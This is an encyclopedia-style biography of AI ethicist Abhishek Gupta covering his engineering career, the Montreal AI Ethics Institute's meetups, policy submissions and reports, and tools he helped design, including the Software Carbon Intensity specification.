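# Abhishek Gupta: from machine learning engineer to founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

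## Education and engineering work, from McGill to Microsoft

Abhishek Gupta (December 20, 1992 – September 30, 2024) was an Indian-born machine learning engineer in Montreal who became one of the city's most visible advocates for artificial intelligence (AI) ethics. In 2018 he and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that promotes public understanding of the subject. He worked as an engineer at Microsoft and later as an adviser at the consultancy Boston Consulting Group. According to *Abhishek Gupta*, a biography from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), where he was a fellow, he also led the drafting of a method for calculating software's carbon emissions that is now an ISO standard.

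Gupta trained as an engineer, took up AI ethics in earnest at 24, and spent his last years advising companies on responsible AI. When Tech Brew's *Coworking* (2023) asked him to explain his job to someone outside technology, he answered, "Taming machines and the humans building those machines." A machine learning engineer is a programmer who builds and runs software that learns patterns from data. AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, including bias, privacy, accountability and effects on work and the environment. Responsible AI means the procedures, roles and tools an organisation uses to try to make its AI systems meet ethical and legal standards.

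People who worked with Gupta describe him as an organiser. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac told Akif, "Some talk, others act. Abhishek belongs to the latter category," for *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (2019), a profile in McGill University's alumni magazine. Dilhac co-directed the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for developing AI responsibly, and Gupta had helped him gather public comment on it. Butalid credited Gupta with putting Montreal "on the global map" in AI ethics, in a memorial speech printed in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Honouring Abhishek Gupta at the Montreal Startup Community Awards 2024* (2024). Gupta had earlier won recognition from outside the institute when the same awards named him Community Organizer of the Year for 2018.

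| Date | Stage of career |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Bachelor's degree in computer science, McGill University |
| After graduation | Software engineer at Ericsson |
| 2017 | Mental health startup; United Nations summit in Geneva; first public meetups on AI ethics |
| 2018 | Research on automation in finance at Concordia University; launch of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute; arrival at Microsoft |
| 2018 to at least May 2021 | Machine learning engineer at Microsoft |
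| By June 2023, until 2024 | Responsible AI adviser at BCG, latterly as a director |

### Schooling and first job

Gupta's family bought its first computer when he was in grade two, for almost half the price of a new car. He told Akif that in grade six he came first in India out of 30,000 entrants in the National Cyber Olympiad, a computing contest for schoolchildren. He is the only source for that ranking. He went to Delhi Public School and then to McGill in Montreal, where he earned his degree in 2015, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024).

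Gupta's interest in AI began at McGill with an introductory course taught by Joëlle Pineau, who later headed Facebook's AI research laboratory in Montreal. He did not go on to a doctorate, and BCG listed his bachelor's as his only degree. He was also drawn to business and took part in the Dobson Cup, the university's annual startup competition. Butalid, his future co-founder, was associate director of the centre that ran it.

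He remained involved with McGill afterwards. His author page at The Conversation lists him as an AI ethics researcher there from 2017, without specifying the kind of appointment. Part of his work there was teaching. His website describes a series of four introductory workshops on the ethical development of AI for McGill's students, faculty, staff and alumni. In April 2021 he gave a guest lecture in the applied machine learning course on putting AI ethics into practice in industry and research.

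His first engineering job was as a software engineer at Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecommunications equipment, and it is much less well documented. The institute's obituary mentions it in one sentence, without dates or projects, and BCG's biography of him omits it.

### The startup and the Geneva summit

By 2017 Gupta was building a company that used deep learning to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment. He did not name the company to Akif, but it was very probably aifred, later Aifred Health, a Montreal startup that McGill students and alumni formed in January 2017. MIT Solve's *aifred*, an entry in a 2017 competition for ideas on brain health, lists an Abhishek Gupta as team leader and project lead. The entry does not identify him as the future ethicist, but the product fits Gupta's description, and the competition took place in the year he said he was working on the startup.

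The company wanted to replace guesswork in treating depression. Doctors can choose among dozens of drugs and several kinds of therapy, but they have little basis for predicting which will help a particular patient. In *Deep Learning*, a medical journal article, four of aifred's co-founders cited a large trial in which only about a third of patients improved on the first treatment, and fewer on each later one (Benrimoh, Israel and colleagues, 2017). Their proposed system would use a patient's symptoms, background and treatment history, along with genetic and brain-imaging data when available.

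Training would have two stages. First, the network would learn to compress patient records into a smaller set of features and reconstruct the originals from them, without using patient outcomes. To do this, it would have to learn which facts about patients tend to go together. It would then train on clinical trials with recorded outcomes and learn to connect those features with recovery.

Benrimoh and colleagues hoped for 60 to 80% accuracy in picking the most effective treatment. They called these numbers rough, having reasoned by analogy from a study that had identified suicide attempts from medical records. They also compared the hoped-for accuracy with the one-third success rate in the depression trial, which makes the software look better than it should because the share of patients who get better on a drug and the accuracy of a forecast are different quantities. Getting enough data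 was a harder problem, since the trial had cost $35 million and enrolled 4,041 patients, and the company would need tens of thousands. The co-founders also warned that unrepresentative records would bias the system and that doctors might not trust recommendations they could not interpret. Bias and transparency became regular subjects of Gupta's talks and interviews.

Gupta seems to have been involved in the company only early on and briefly. He was not among the four co-founders who signed the article. In December 2017, when McGill Health e-News reported that the startup had reached the top ten in the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million international contest, David Benrimoh spoke for it as chief executive. The company won second place and $1 million in June 2021, as Fortier reported in *D3-backed Aifred Health takes second place in the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE* (2021). Aifred Health later announced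 that Canada's health regulator had approved its device for sale.

By then Gupta had long since turned to other work, a change he dated to the AI for Good Global Summit, held in Geneva on June 7–9, 2017. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, organised the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, which also ran the contest that aifred had entered. Most of the agenda was about using AI against poverty, hunger and disease. The organisers also promised, in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017), to look for ways to develop the technology safely and ethically. The ITU's report on the event, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), has a chapter on ethics.

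Gupta told Akif that the discussions showed him that one startup "could make a small impact", whereas "the bigger crisis emerging was this issue of ethics in AI." He reasoned that a good company might improve the treatment of one illness, while the standards for building AI affect patients, borrowers and job applicants everywhere, and he thought he could help shape the debate about those standards. The trade-off is hard to judge in hindsight because Aifred Health ended up with an approved medical device, while a contribution to a public debate has no comparable product or measure.

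The story also differs slightly from his own records. Gupta's dated list of talks describes him as organiser of a Montreal delegation at the 2017 summit, there to discuss "AI Ethics work being done in Montreal", and the conference FWD50 introduced him as having formed and led it. He therefore already had more than a passing interest in AI ethics, and Geneva probably turned a sideline into his main occupation. By October he was speaking at the Montreal AI Symposium on transparency as a necessary practice for ethical AI, and in May 2018 he returned to the Geneva summit as the head of Canada's delegation.

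Gupta had organised the 2017 delegation on behalf of District 3, Concordia University's innovation centre in Montreal, which also supported Aifred Health. In 2018 he did research there on how automation would affect jobs in Canada's financial services industry. He wrote three articles for the centre: an introduction to the effects of automation in finance, a history of AI in the industry, and an account of the "ecosystem" around the two. Employers wanted advice on the subject. At a conference of the Canadian German Chamber of Industry and Commerce in Montreal, he took part as an AI expert in a session on how to prevent unemployment in particular sectors as machines replaced staff.

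### Machine learning at Microsoft

Gupta probably joined Microsoft between May and the end of 2018. In NewCities' *Abhishek Gupta* (2018), a profile dated May 7, he gave McGill and District 3 as his bases and did not mention Microsoft. A short profile can omit an employer, so he may have joined earlier. The Conversation dates the job from 2018. A version of Gupta's website that lists talks up to at least September 2018 describes him as "a Software Engineer doing machine learning" at Microsoft in Montreal, and in March 2019 Akif introduced him as one of the company's machine learning engineers.

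He worked in Commercial Software Engineering (CSE), a Microsoft group that built software with customers. According to Microsoft's *Behind The Code*, CSE served the largest companies and non-profits in the world and charged nothing for its labour or code. Its engineers worked alongside the customer's developers and taught them enough to bring the project into everyday use. Earlier projects had included AI for sustainable farming, image recognition to protect rhinos in South Africa, and faster payments for the travel industry.

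Microsoft explains its reasons for this generosity in *Who We Are*, an introduction to Industry Solutions Engineering (ISE), which appears to be the same group under a newer name. Working on customers' problems gives the engineers practical experience that helps Microsoft improve its products, and they write tools that make its platforms easier for other developers to use.

A machine learning engineer in such a group did more than train models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in ISE* suggests that a project team first asked whether the customer needed machine learning at all, then examined the data and ran a feasibility study. After that, the team built a model, prepared it for production and monitored how it behaved in use.

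There is no public record of which of these projects Gupta worked on, or for whom. BCG later wrote that his team "helped solve the toughest technical challenges faced by Microsoft's biggest customers", but this closely resembles Microsoft's own publicity for the group and gives little detail about his part in the work. *Microsoft CSE's Machine Learning Best Practices*, a public collection of guides that he kept on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows more about what concerned him at work. It was a modest project, with 16 recorded changes and no formal release. It aimed to answer questions such as how to deploy a model, which type of neural network to try first, and how to make a model comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Gupta treated legal compliance as one of the things an engineer should know how to do. He still featured the collection on his GitHub page, under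 the username atg-abhishek, after he had moved to BCG.

His talks from the period show a related interest in how engineers keep records. In spring 2021 he helped organise a workshop at a machine learning conference on negative results and post-mortems of failed projects. A month later he gave a talk on the laboratory notebook as a way of "bringing science back to data science".

Gupta also sat on an ethics board inside CSE. Akif called it an AI ethics review board, as did *Abhishek Gupta*, a biography from IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium. Other biographies, including BCG's, call it the CSE Responsible AI Board, so it was probably renamed. It apparently covered only one engineering group. For the whole company, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets the rules and reviews sensitive uses, and its Aether Committee advises senior leaders.

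The board's decisions are not public. No public account describes its powers or a case in which Gupta stopped or changed a customer's project.

Microsoft has, however, published the review process that every machine learning project in ISE goes through. It starts while the project is still a prospect, with a review document and an impact assessment. The team has to consider whether a social remedy or simpler software would do the job, whom the system would affect, how people might misuse it, whether the training data resembles the data the model will process in use, and whether a person could reverse the model's decisions. The team may then narrow the project or redefine the problem, and it looks for suitable tools, such as Fairlearn, which helps engineers measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. The team can revise the document throughout the project.

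Both of Gupta's earlier subjects would have needed close attention under these rules, because Microsoft lists health care and loans among the "consequential decisions" that call for ethical discussion. Under the published procedure, however, the project team answers the questions about its own work, and Microsoft mentions no board or anyone else with authority to halt a project. A body like the one Gupta sat on could have provided that independent check, but it is unknown whether it did, and the current procedure may date from after his time there.

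Gupta was still a machine learning engineer at Microsoft and still on the board on May 25, 2021, according to a biography of that date, *Abhishek Gupta* (2021), which the Council of Canadian Academies published when he served on one of its expert panels. He later left for BCG.

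## Founding and running the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

### The meetups

Gupta started his public meetups on AI ethics in 2017 because he worried that the most important debates were taking place in private. Public events on AI tended to be lectures, which left ordinary citizens out. He wanted to build what he called public competence, so that citizens would know enough about AI to take part in the debate. In *AI Ethics* (Gupta, 2019), a post about a meetup on smart cities, he recalled the series as an experiment in opening a broad subject to people who often had no background in AI.

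The meetups were free and took place about twice a month. Gupta announced each one online with guiding questions and a reading list, and for some sessions he made the reading compulsory. For an evening on discrimination by algorithms he set one text for beginners and another for "veterans". Members could begin the argument beforehand on the messaging service Slack.

The session lasted an hour and a half. One timetable, in *AI Ethics*, a notice from Montreal AI Governance, Ethics & Safety (the group's present name on the events site Meetup), allowed five minutes for an introduction and fifty for discussion in small groups. The groups then spent half an hour presenting summaries and taking comments from the rest, and the last five minutes went to feedback. On the discrimination evening, Gupta cut the group work to twenty minutes and gave most of the time to debate, with three minutes for each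 presentation and four for cross-questioning. McGill University, an outside host, described the same basic method two years later in *Discussion with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute* (2019). The organisers promised to send out readings a week ahead, divide people into small groups and then bring everyone back together.

The format suited a mixed crowd. Akif described an older high school teacher and a young university student debating self-driving cars with specialists finishing their doctorates. Shared reading gave participants a common subject to argue about, and everyone had time to speak in the small groups, but the compulsory homework probably kept some people away.

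By March 2019 the meetups had attracted more than 1,400 participants, according to Akif. Five months later Gupta put the group's membership at over 1,000. Neither number shows how many different people came to a discussion, since the first may count regulars many times and the second may include members who never attended. Akif's profile is also less independent than its place in McGill's alumni magazine suggests. By June 2020 a Mo Akif, very probably the same person, was the institute's director of communications and the press contact on its *Analysis of COVI, Mila's Contact Tracing Application* (2020). The Community Organizer of the Year award for 2018, which Gupta won for building this community, is better evidence of local standing.

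### Seven principles and a report

On November 3, 2017, the Université de Montréal opened its draft of the Montreal Declaration to public comment, which soon gave the group a document to work on. The draft was based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Marc-Antoine Dilhac told Akif that Gupta "organized seven meetings in no time" to review each of the seven principles.

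The group's own notices suggest fewer meetings. Meetup's *AI Ethics*, the notice for the third session, covered knowledge and democracy together, and another notice invited members to combine the results of "the previous 4 sessions" into one submission. That makes five meetings, though Gupta may have held others. The members also planned to publish any significant changes they wanted as a separate document.

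Dilhac said that Gupta and his team went on to prepare "a substantive report" and had "no doubt contributed" to the Declaration's success. He knew the consultation from the inside, but he was also one of Gupta's biggest supporters, and he gave no example of a passage that changed because of the report. The text did change a good deal. According to the Montréal Declaration's organisers, the final version has ten principles. It drops justice and knowledge from the headline values and adds solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability. But the organisers held 15 workshops of their own with more than 500 people, so it is impossible to tell which changes, if any, came from Gupta's group.

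### One founder or two

In early 2017, Gupta asked Renjie Butalid for advice on funding an AI ethics community. Butalid recalled in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Open Letter* (2024) that he told Gupta to "build a startup organization around the community, and the resources will follow." Butalid registered the institute's web address in May 2018, and the two launched the institute that month. Gupta was its public face and led the research, while Butalid worked on operations, fundraising and partnerships.

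Sources disagree about who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, largely because of the job titles it used. The institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* lists Gupta as "Founder" and Butalid as "Co-founder". Gupta signed most of the institute's documents as founder without mentioning Butalid, so someone who read only those would count one founder. The titles make some sense, because Gupta started the meetups alone and Butalid helped turn them into an organisation. This history probably also explains why the June 2020 press release dates the founding to 2017, when the meetups began, while other accounts date it to 2018.

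Many more people soon joined the institute's work. In 2019 it planned to take on ten researchers for a year-long fellowship, and the January 2021 report lists a team of twelve. Marianna Ganapini was faculty director and introduced that report's chapter on misinformation. Victoria Heath, a researcher, summarised academic papers for the report, including one on approaches to AI ethics in East Asia. Connor Wright managed partnerships, introduced the chapter on privacy and wrote a paper with Gupta on how universities should teach after the pandemic. Camylle Lanteigne and Allison Cohen were AI ethics researchers who worked mainly on policy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) named Lanteigne and Gupta as contacts for its response to the European Commission's white paper on AI, and Cohen helped lead the two submissions described below.

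### From workshop to submission

When the pandemic ended in-person meetings, Gupta moved the discussions online and opened them to people outside Montreal. The institute gave up its old Meetup group, which Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance & Safety Canada now runs, according to Meetup's *What we're about*. In 2020 the institute held workshops on Scotland's AI strategy, the European white paper and several other policies. One workshop contributed to *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), a report to the US National Security Commission on AI. The staff studied the policy document, invited the public to discuss it, and wrote a response that drew on their own study and the discussion.

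The submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and trademarks, shows how this worked. WIPO wanted views on how the law should treat works and inventions made by or with the help of AI. WIPO says it published a revised list of questions on May 29, 2020, and discussed them at an online session from July 7 to 9. The institute held its workshop on July 5.

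There are two versions of the submission. The one that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gave WIPO does not mention a workshop. The longer one, which the institute posted on August 6 as *Submission to World Intellectual Property Organization on IP & AI* (2020), credits the participants. Cohen and Gupta were the contacts for both.

In both versions, the institute opposed giving AI systems intellectual property rights. It argued that patents exist to encourage people to invest time and money in inventing, and that they cannot motivate software. Similarly, nobody proposes giving self-driving cars demerit points to make them safer. A supporter of such patents could reply that the company behind the system does respond to incentives. The institute partly answered this by proposing that the human creators hold the rights.

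The institute also feared that patents would reward secrecy. An inventor normally has to explain how an invention came about, but deep learning systems are hard to explain. A company might present that obscurity as originality, credit the AI with the invention and deny responsibility for any harm. The institute added that rights for AI would encourage people to regard machines as their equals and distract from bias, exploited labour and lost privacy. It also said that people supply the data, choose the goals and assemble the parts that make an AI invention new.

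In its submission, the institute suggested that WIPO could create a category of invention that the AI would not own but that others could not freely copy. It also suggested making data patentable, which it thought would lead companies to budget more for good data and perhaps pay the individuals who provided it. The institute did not discuss the risk that patents would make the data harder for others to use.

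The longer version, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), adds some new material, including a comparison of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, to a microscope in the hands of a human inventor. The only addition it attributes to "our community members" is their belief that Uber settled a legal dispute over a woman killed by one of its self-driving cars to avoid disclosing its data and model in court. This is the weakest passage in the document, because the institute offered no evidence of Uber's motive and then stated as fact that neither Uber nor its lawyers knew where the flaw in the software was. The staff appear to have written the main argument and then added a participant's guess.

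The longer version also came out a month after the session it addressed. WIPO received almost 100 written submissions for that session and the next, and its account of the process does not single out the institute's.

### The dispute over a contact-tracing app

In June 2020 the institute criticised Mila, a far more powerful AI research institute in Montreal, over COVI, a phone app Mila had designed to slow the spread of COVID-19. Yoshua Bengio was Mila's scientific director. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2020) explained in *COVI White Paper* how the app would work. Phones would use Bluetooth to detect other phones nearby, and users would enter details such as their symptoms, medical conditions and occupation. A machine learning model would use this information to estimate each person's risk of infection, whereas most such apps could only tell users whether they had been near someone who tested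 positive. COVI would then give advice that matched the risk, without displaying the number. Each phone would keep its owner's record of contacts, and a non-profit would manage any data that users agreed to share.

Cohen, Gupta, Ganapini, Lanteigne, Heath and Tania De Gasperis published *Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* on June 9, 2020. They questioned how far Mila had considered the diversity of the app's users, and challenged its assumptions about how users would behave and how useful the app would be. They also said Mila had left questions about transparency, accountability and security unanswered. Their tone was courteous. They called Mila's own risk analysis "excellent" and hoped their points would help the designers of other apps. The press release two days later was blunter and called the proposal "too vague".

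The critique put Gupta's institute at odds with Dilhac. In Mila's *A smart and ethical contact-tracing app to fight COVID-19*, Dilhac, Bengio and six others defended COVI as a "real-world test" of the Montreal Declaration's principles. They stressed that using the app would be voluntary and promised to publish the code.

The Canadian government had already rejected the app when the institute's critique appeared, so the critique cannot have caused the federal decision, although Mila was still negotiating with Quebec. Patriquin (2020) reported the decision on June 4 in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*. An unnamed source told him that officials were uneasy about how much data COVI would collect, including age, gender, location and medical history. Several provinces preferred a simpler system from Apple and Google that recorded only proximity.

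Mila seems never to have answered the institute directly. In a June 11 statement, *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, Bengio and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, acknowledged "legitimate concerns" from citizens and experts but did not name any critic. Bengio responded more fully to another group. *Analyse sur l'application de notification de contacts COVI* (Langlois, 2020), an assessment for a Quebec research network, printed his replies in boxes beside the criticisms. In one reply, he conceded that the evidence for the app's benefits came from simulations and that they still needed to be tested in a real trial.

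On July 14, Bengio and colleagues added a note to their paper saying they would not release COVI to the public, to avoid competing with the government's choice. They still planned to share the code with researchers and other countries. Ottawa launched its own app, COVID Alert, on July 31, according to the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App*.

### The newsletter and the reports

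The institute published *The AI Ethics Brief*, a weekly email newsletter containing event notices and plain-language summaries of research and news. Gupta wrote many of the summaries and invited researchers to present their own work.

The *State of AI Ethics Report* gathered similar material into long surveys. Six volumes appeared between June 2020 and February 2022, at first about every three months. The third, from January 2021, has well over 130 pages. Most chapters open with remarks by a specialist or a member of staff. A section called "Go Deep" then summarises academic papers, with each summary credited to its writer, and "Go Wide" covers press articles more briefly. Gupta wrote the press summaries.

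Later volumes had more original writing. The fourth opens with an essay by the historian Edward Higgs on the unscientific past of facial analysis. Gupta added a section of staff opinion to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) because readers had asked for one. That volume also covered the environment, creative work and geopolitics, and featured scholars working in Singapore and Mexico.

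The reports gave readers with little time a free guide to a crowded field, with pointers to the original papers, but the selection depended on the staff's taste. In the institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Gupta called the report a "humble attempt at curating" and said it was not comprehensive. He also observed that discussion in the field concentrated heavily on the Western world. His website, however, describes Volume 6 as "a comprehensive overview" of the key issues of 2021.

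### Money and independence

The institute relied on donations, sponsors and people's willingness to contribute. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Gupta called the institute's report series "a labor of love". *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) asked readers for money to pay for staff and software, and invited organisations to support future editions.

The sponsors of the January 2021 volume included BCG Gamma, the data science arm of Boston Consulting Group, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research centre. The volume has a contribution from BCG before Gupta's introduction, and Kathryn Hume, the interim head of Borealis AI, introduced its chapter on discrimination. Gupta later worked for BCG.

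Gupta was a Microsoft engineer at the time, and one of the articles he summarised was a Microsoft blog post about the company's efforts against disinformation. He disclosed his employer in the institute's reports and submissions, but this does not remove the conflict of interest. There is no sign that sponsors or Microsoft dictated what the institute published. The same volume begins with a long essay attacking Google for dismissing the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, so the editors were willing to criticise a large technology company, although Google was Microsoft's competitor and not a sponsor.

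### Was it the world's largest?

Gupta's profile at The Conversation credits him with building "the largest community driven, public consultation group on AI Ethics in the world", but gives no figures and names no other group for comparison. His 1,400 participants outnumber the roughly 500 people in the Montreal Declaration's official workshops. However, the Declaration's organisers reached their total in three months, while Gupta's covers more than a year and may count some people more than once.

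The institute's record of consultations is also mixed. Its *Public Consultations* page lists eight responses to governments and other bodies, and mentions public workshops or meetups for five of them. The claim may be true of groups that met regularly and were open to anyone, but nobody seems to have made the comparison needed to prove it.

### The institute since 2024

Butalid took over the leadership of the institute after Gupta died in September 2024. Closing it had "felt like the most straightforward option", but he decided against it after talking to colleagues, friends and advisers. In an open letter that December, he said he wanted to build a "fully functioning institute with paid staff, researchers, and funded projects", which suggests it had little of this at the time. *The AI Ethics Brief* then had more than 15,000 subscribers. Butalid set a target of 100,000 and restarted it as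 a fortnightly publication.

He also revived the *State of AI Ethics Report*, which had lapsed during Gupta's lifetime, after February 2022. Volume 7, dedicated to Gupta, came out in November 2025 and Volume 8 in November 2026. The institute has also continued to take part in policy debates, giving a Canadian parliamentary committee a statement on the use of AI to set prices.

In its obituary for Gupta, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute said it would create an award in his name. Two months later, Butalid wrote of a scholarship or seminar series at McGill. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of any of these.

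## Turning ethical principles into tools for engineers

By 2021 Gupta thought people in AI ethics broadly agreed on the principles but had done too little with them. "Now it's really a matter of trying it out," he told Sivek for *Principal Components* (2021), an interview published by the software company Alteryx. He compared an engineer facing dozens of guidelines to a dieter handed 25 diets who doesn't know where to start. He wanted organisations to try the principles on real projects and publish their failures as well as their successes.

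Sivek introduced Gupta as the author of a forthcoming book, *Actionable AI Ethics*. As of December 2026, the book seems to be unpublished. Gupta put related material online, including a website with the book's title and at least a dozen short articles in 2021 on subjects such as how to build an ethics team.

He also helped design four tools. He and his co-authors asked a panel of outside experts to check the contents of only the first.

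### A checklist for mental health software

The Canada Protocol is a checklist for people who want to use AI in mental health care or suicide prevention, a field Gupta knew from his startup. Carl Mörch, a doctoral student in psychology at the Université du Québec à Montréal, led the project and designed the checklist with Gupta. Brian Mishara, a psychology professor at the same university, supervised.

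The checklist has 38 items in five groups: a description of the system, privacy and transparency, security, health risks, and biases. A team building an app to detect suicidal users, for example, would have to state who is legally accountable for the app's decisions and what happens in a crisis. It would also estimate how often the app might miss someone at risk or raise a false alarm. The checklist has no pass mark because it is meant to guide developers, not punish them.

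Mörch, Gupta and Mishara (2019) explain in *Canada Protocol* how they chose the items. Mörch and Gupta met twice a month for six months and collected about 450 ethical concerns from existing reports and declarations. They removed duplicates and unclear items, which left 329. Mörch then cut everything unsuited to mental health, leaving about 44.

The draft then went through a Delphi consultation, in which experts comment anonymously over several rounds and see the group's combined answers in between. Sixteen experts took part in the first round in 2018. The rule was to keep an item unchanged if at least 80% approved of it and to drop it if no more than half did. Eight of the sixteen returned to review the revised items. The published checklist has 38 items, although one passage of the article gives the final number as 40.

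The experts rated the checklist's relevance at 4.06 out of 5 on average, but they were much less sure that anyone would use it. Three said AI developers would use it and thirteen were uncertain. Two said mental health professionals would, three said they would not, and eleven were uncertain. All sixteen experts specialised in technology for mental health or suicide prevention, so they may have been poorly placed to predict what ordinary software developers would do. Mörch and colleagues suggested a further consultation with more engineers and ethicists.

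They called the protocol the first "validated" tool of its kind, meaning experts had agreed on its contents. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether teams that use it build safer products.

### A green light before release

Gupta's next proposal was meant to spare engineers the paperwork. In a short workshop paper, *Green Lighting ML*, he and Erick Galinkin of the cybersecurity company Rapid7 looked at what happens when the people who build a machine learning model hand it to the engineers who will run it (Gupta and Galinkin, 2020).

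Engineers who receive a model may not know its weaknesses. An attacker might copy it by sending it many queries, reconstruct private training data from its answers, or feed it inputs altered to cause errors. Researchers had already designed standard documents that describe a model or dataset and its limits, but few teams used them. Gupta and Galinkin suspected that the documents took too much work for too little benefit.

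Software teams already use systems that test code whenever someone changes it and show a green light if it passes. Gupta and Galinkin wanted to add security and ethics checks to those systems, so that an engineer could see at a glance whether a model was ready. They cited a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems.

The idea works better for security than for ethics. A program can test whether small changes to an image fool a model, but not whether a company should build the model. Deon, one of the tools Gupta and Galinkin recommended, only partly automates its ethics checks, so a green light might mean little more than that someone ticked the boxes. They left a risk-scoring method, the prototype and trials with real organisations to future work, and none of these seems to have followed.

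### Advice to a US commission

In January 2021 Gupta applied the same thinking to government. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, had recommended practices for agencies that build or use AI. In a report responding to the recommendations, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute praised the commission for going beyond principles and offered a four-part framework.

The framework's information exchange would let agencies learn from one another. Each team would record which techniques it had tried, for instance to reduce bias in a language model, and what had failed. Teams starting similar projects could subscribe to these records.

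Gupta adapted the "Three Ways of Responsible AI" from a set of rules for teams that both build and run software:

- Colleagues hold one another accountable for improving the whole system.
- They give feedback that is fast, visible and accurate.
- They keep learning and applying what they learn.

Teams would use standard feedback forms and review each project when it ended. They would also hold "pre-mortems", meetings to imagine the worst outcomes and plan for them, much as the military does in wargames.

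A third part of the framework was a grid for ranking ethical problems by likelihood and severity, so that a team with little time could start with the most serious. The last part dealt with complexity. Gupta thought developers should not have to choose among dozens of ethics tools but should have enough freedom to adapt the recommended ones to their projects.

He borrowed a measure of success from engineers who keep websites running, who track how quickly they recover from a failure. An agency might measure how long it took to replace a language model after someone reported bias in it. This would reward a fast response, but an agency that never looked for bias could also appear to be doing well because it would have nothing to fix.

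According to *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the commission's final report included an updated version of its advice. There is no public sign that the institute's framework influenced that version or that any agency adopted the Three Ways.

### From a certificate to a carbon score

Gupta's most widely used tool came from his work on the environment, which began with a certificate that nobody seems ever to have issued. In *SECure*, Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley (2020) proposed a label for AI systems that would cover both their social and their environmental effects. Their plan had four parts:

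- **Efficient computing:** developers would use smaller models that need less computing power and lose little accuracy.
- **Federated learning:** models would train on people's own devices, so that companies would not have to gather the data in one place.
- **Data sovereignty:** people would control how companies use their data and could withdraw it.
- **Certification:** products would carry a label like LEED, the rating for green buildings.

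Gupta and his co-authors had noticed that companies often display a certificate without publishing the document that lists which parts of a system the certifier examined, so they wanted to print this information on the certificate itself. Certificates would expire quickly because AI systems change, and automated checks would keep the cost down for small companies.

The four parts of SECure could conflict. Training on personal devices protects privacy, but Gupta and his co-authors admitted that a large data centre might use energy more efficiently. They were also still looking for a formula to measure efficiency and had yet to survey the people who would use the label. After Gupta moved to BCG, his GitHub profile, atg-abhishek, still carried an invitation to collaborate on SECure.

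He made the environmental case to a wider audience in *The Imperative for Sustainable AI Systems*, an essay that won the online magazine The Gradient's first Gradient Prize in 2021. Gupta argued that the pursuit of ever larger models wasted energy and concentrated power in the few organisations that could afford to train them. He cited a speech recognition study in which half the carbon emissions from training came from reducing the error rate by a final 0.3. He also noted that electricity in the most polluting parts of the United States could produce 30 times as much carbon as in the cleanest parts of Canada.

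Gupta advised developers to measure their systems' energy use, train them where and when electricity was cleaner, and treat emissions as a design requirement. He acknowledged that there was still no standard way to report software's environmental impact and pointed readers to the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit whose members include Microsoft and Accenture. He was already helping the foundation write such a standard, the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification.

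He later told Tech Brew that the SCI "emerged from" his research on AI. The foundation's account, *How do you measure software's carbon footprint?*, focuses less on him, saying that companies needed a common way to measure software and that Gupta volunteered to help lead the group developing one.

### How the SCI works

Companies usually report their carbon emissions as annual totals. An engineer might spend weeks making a program more efficient and see no difference in that number. The SCI instead measures emissions each time someone uses the software:

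**SCI = (E × I + M) per R**

The following example is invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Electricity used by the hardware, including machines reserved but idle | 2 kWh |
| I | Carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity | 400 g per kWh |
| M | The software's share of emissions from making and disposing of the hardware | 50 g |
| R | The functional unit, or unit of use | One request, with 10,000 requests in total |

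The electricity produces 2 × 400 = 800 g of carbon. Adding 50 g for the hardware makes 850 g, and dividing by 10,000 requests gives a score of 0.085 g per request. "Carbon" here means all greenhouse gases, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

To find M, a team multiplies the hardware's total manufacturing and disposal emissions by the share of its lifespan and the share of its capacity that the software reserves. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives the example of a device responsible for 1,000 kg of carbon over four years. Reserving the whole device for one hour accounts for about 28 g.

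The team chooses the unit R based on what makes the software's workload grow. R might be a minute of conversation for a video-calling service or a transaction for a banking system. The team must use the same unit for every part of the software.

Companies cannot improve their score by buying carbon offsets or renewable energy certificates. They have to use less electricity or hardware, or run the software where or when electricity is cleaner. The foundation reasons that not emitting a tonne of carbon is better than emitting it and paying for an offset. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), which applied the SCI to AI, accepts this approach because of the many problems with offsets and similar schemes. But the rule also excludes contracts to buy renewable power, and a company whose contract paid for a new wind farm might reasonably object.

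### What the score can miss

Total emissions can rise while the score falls. If engineers in the invented example cut the score from 0.085 g to 0.045 g but the number of requests tripled, total emissions would rise from 850 g to 1,350 g. The score can also fall when nobody has made the software cleaner. If the same machines handled 20,000 requests with the same electricity, the score would halve while emissions stayed at 850 g. The foundation's statement that reducing a score is "only possible through the elimination of emissions" is therefore too strong.

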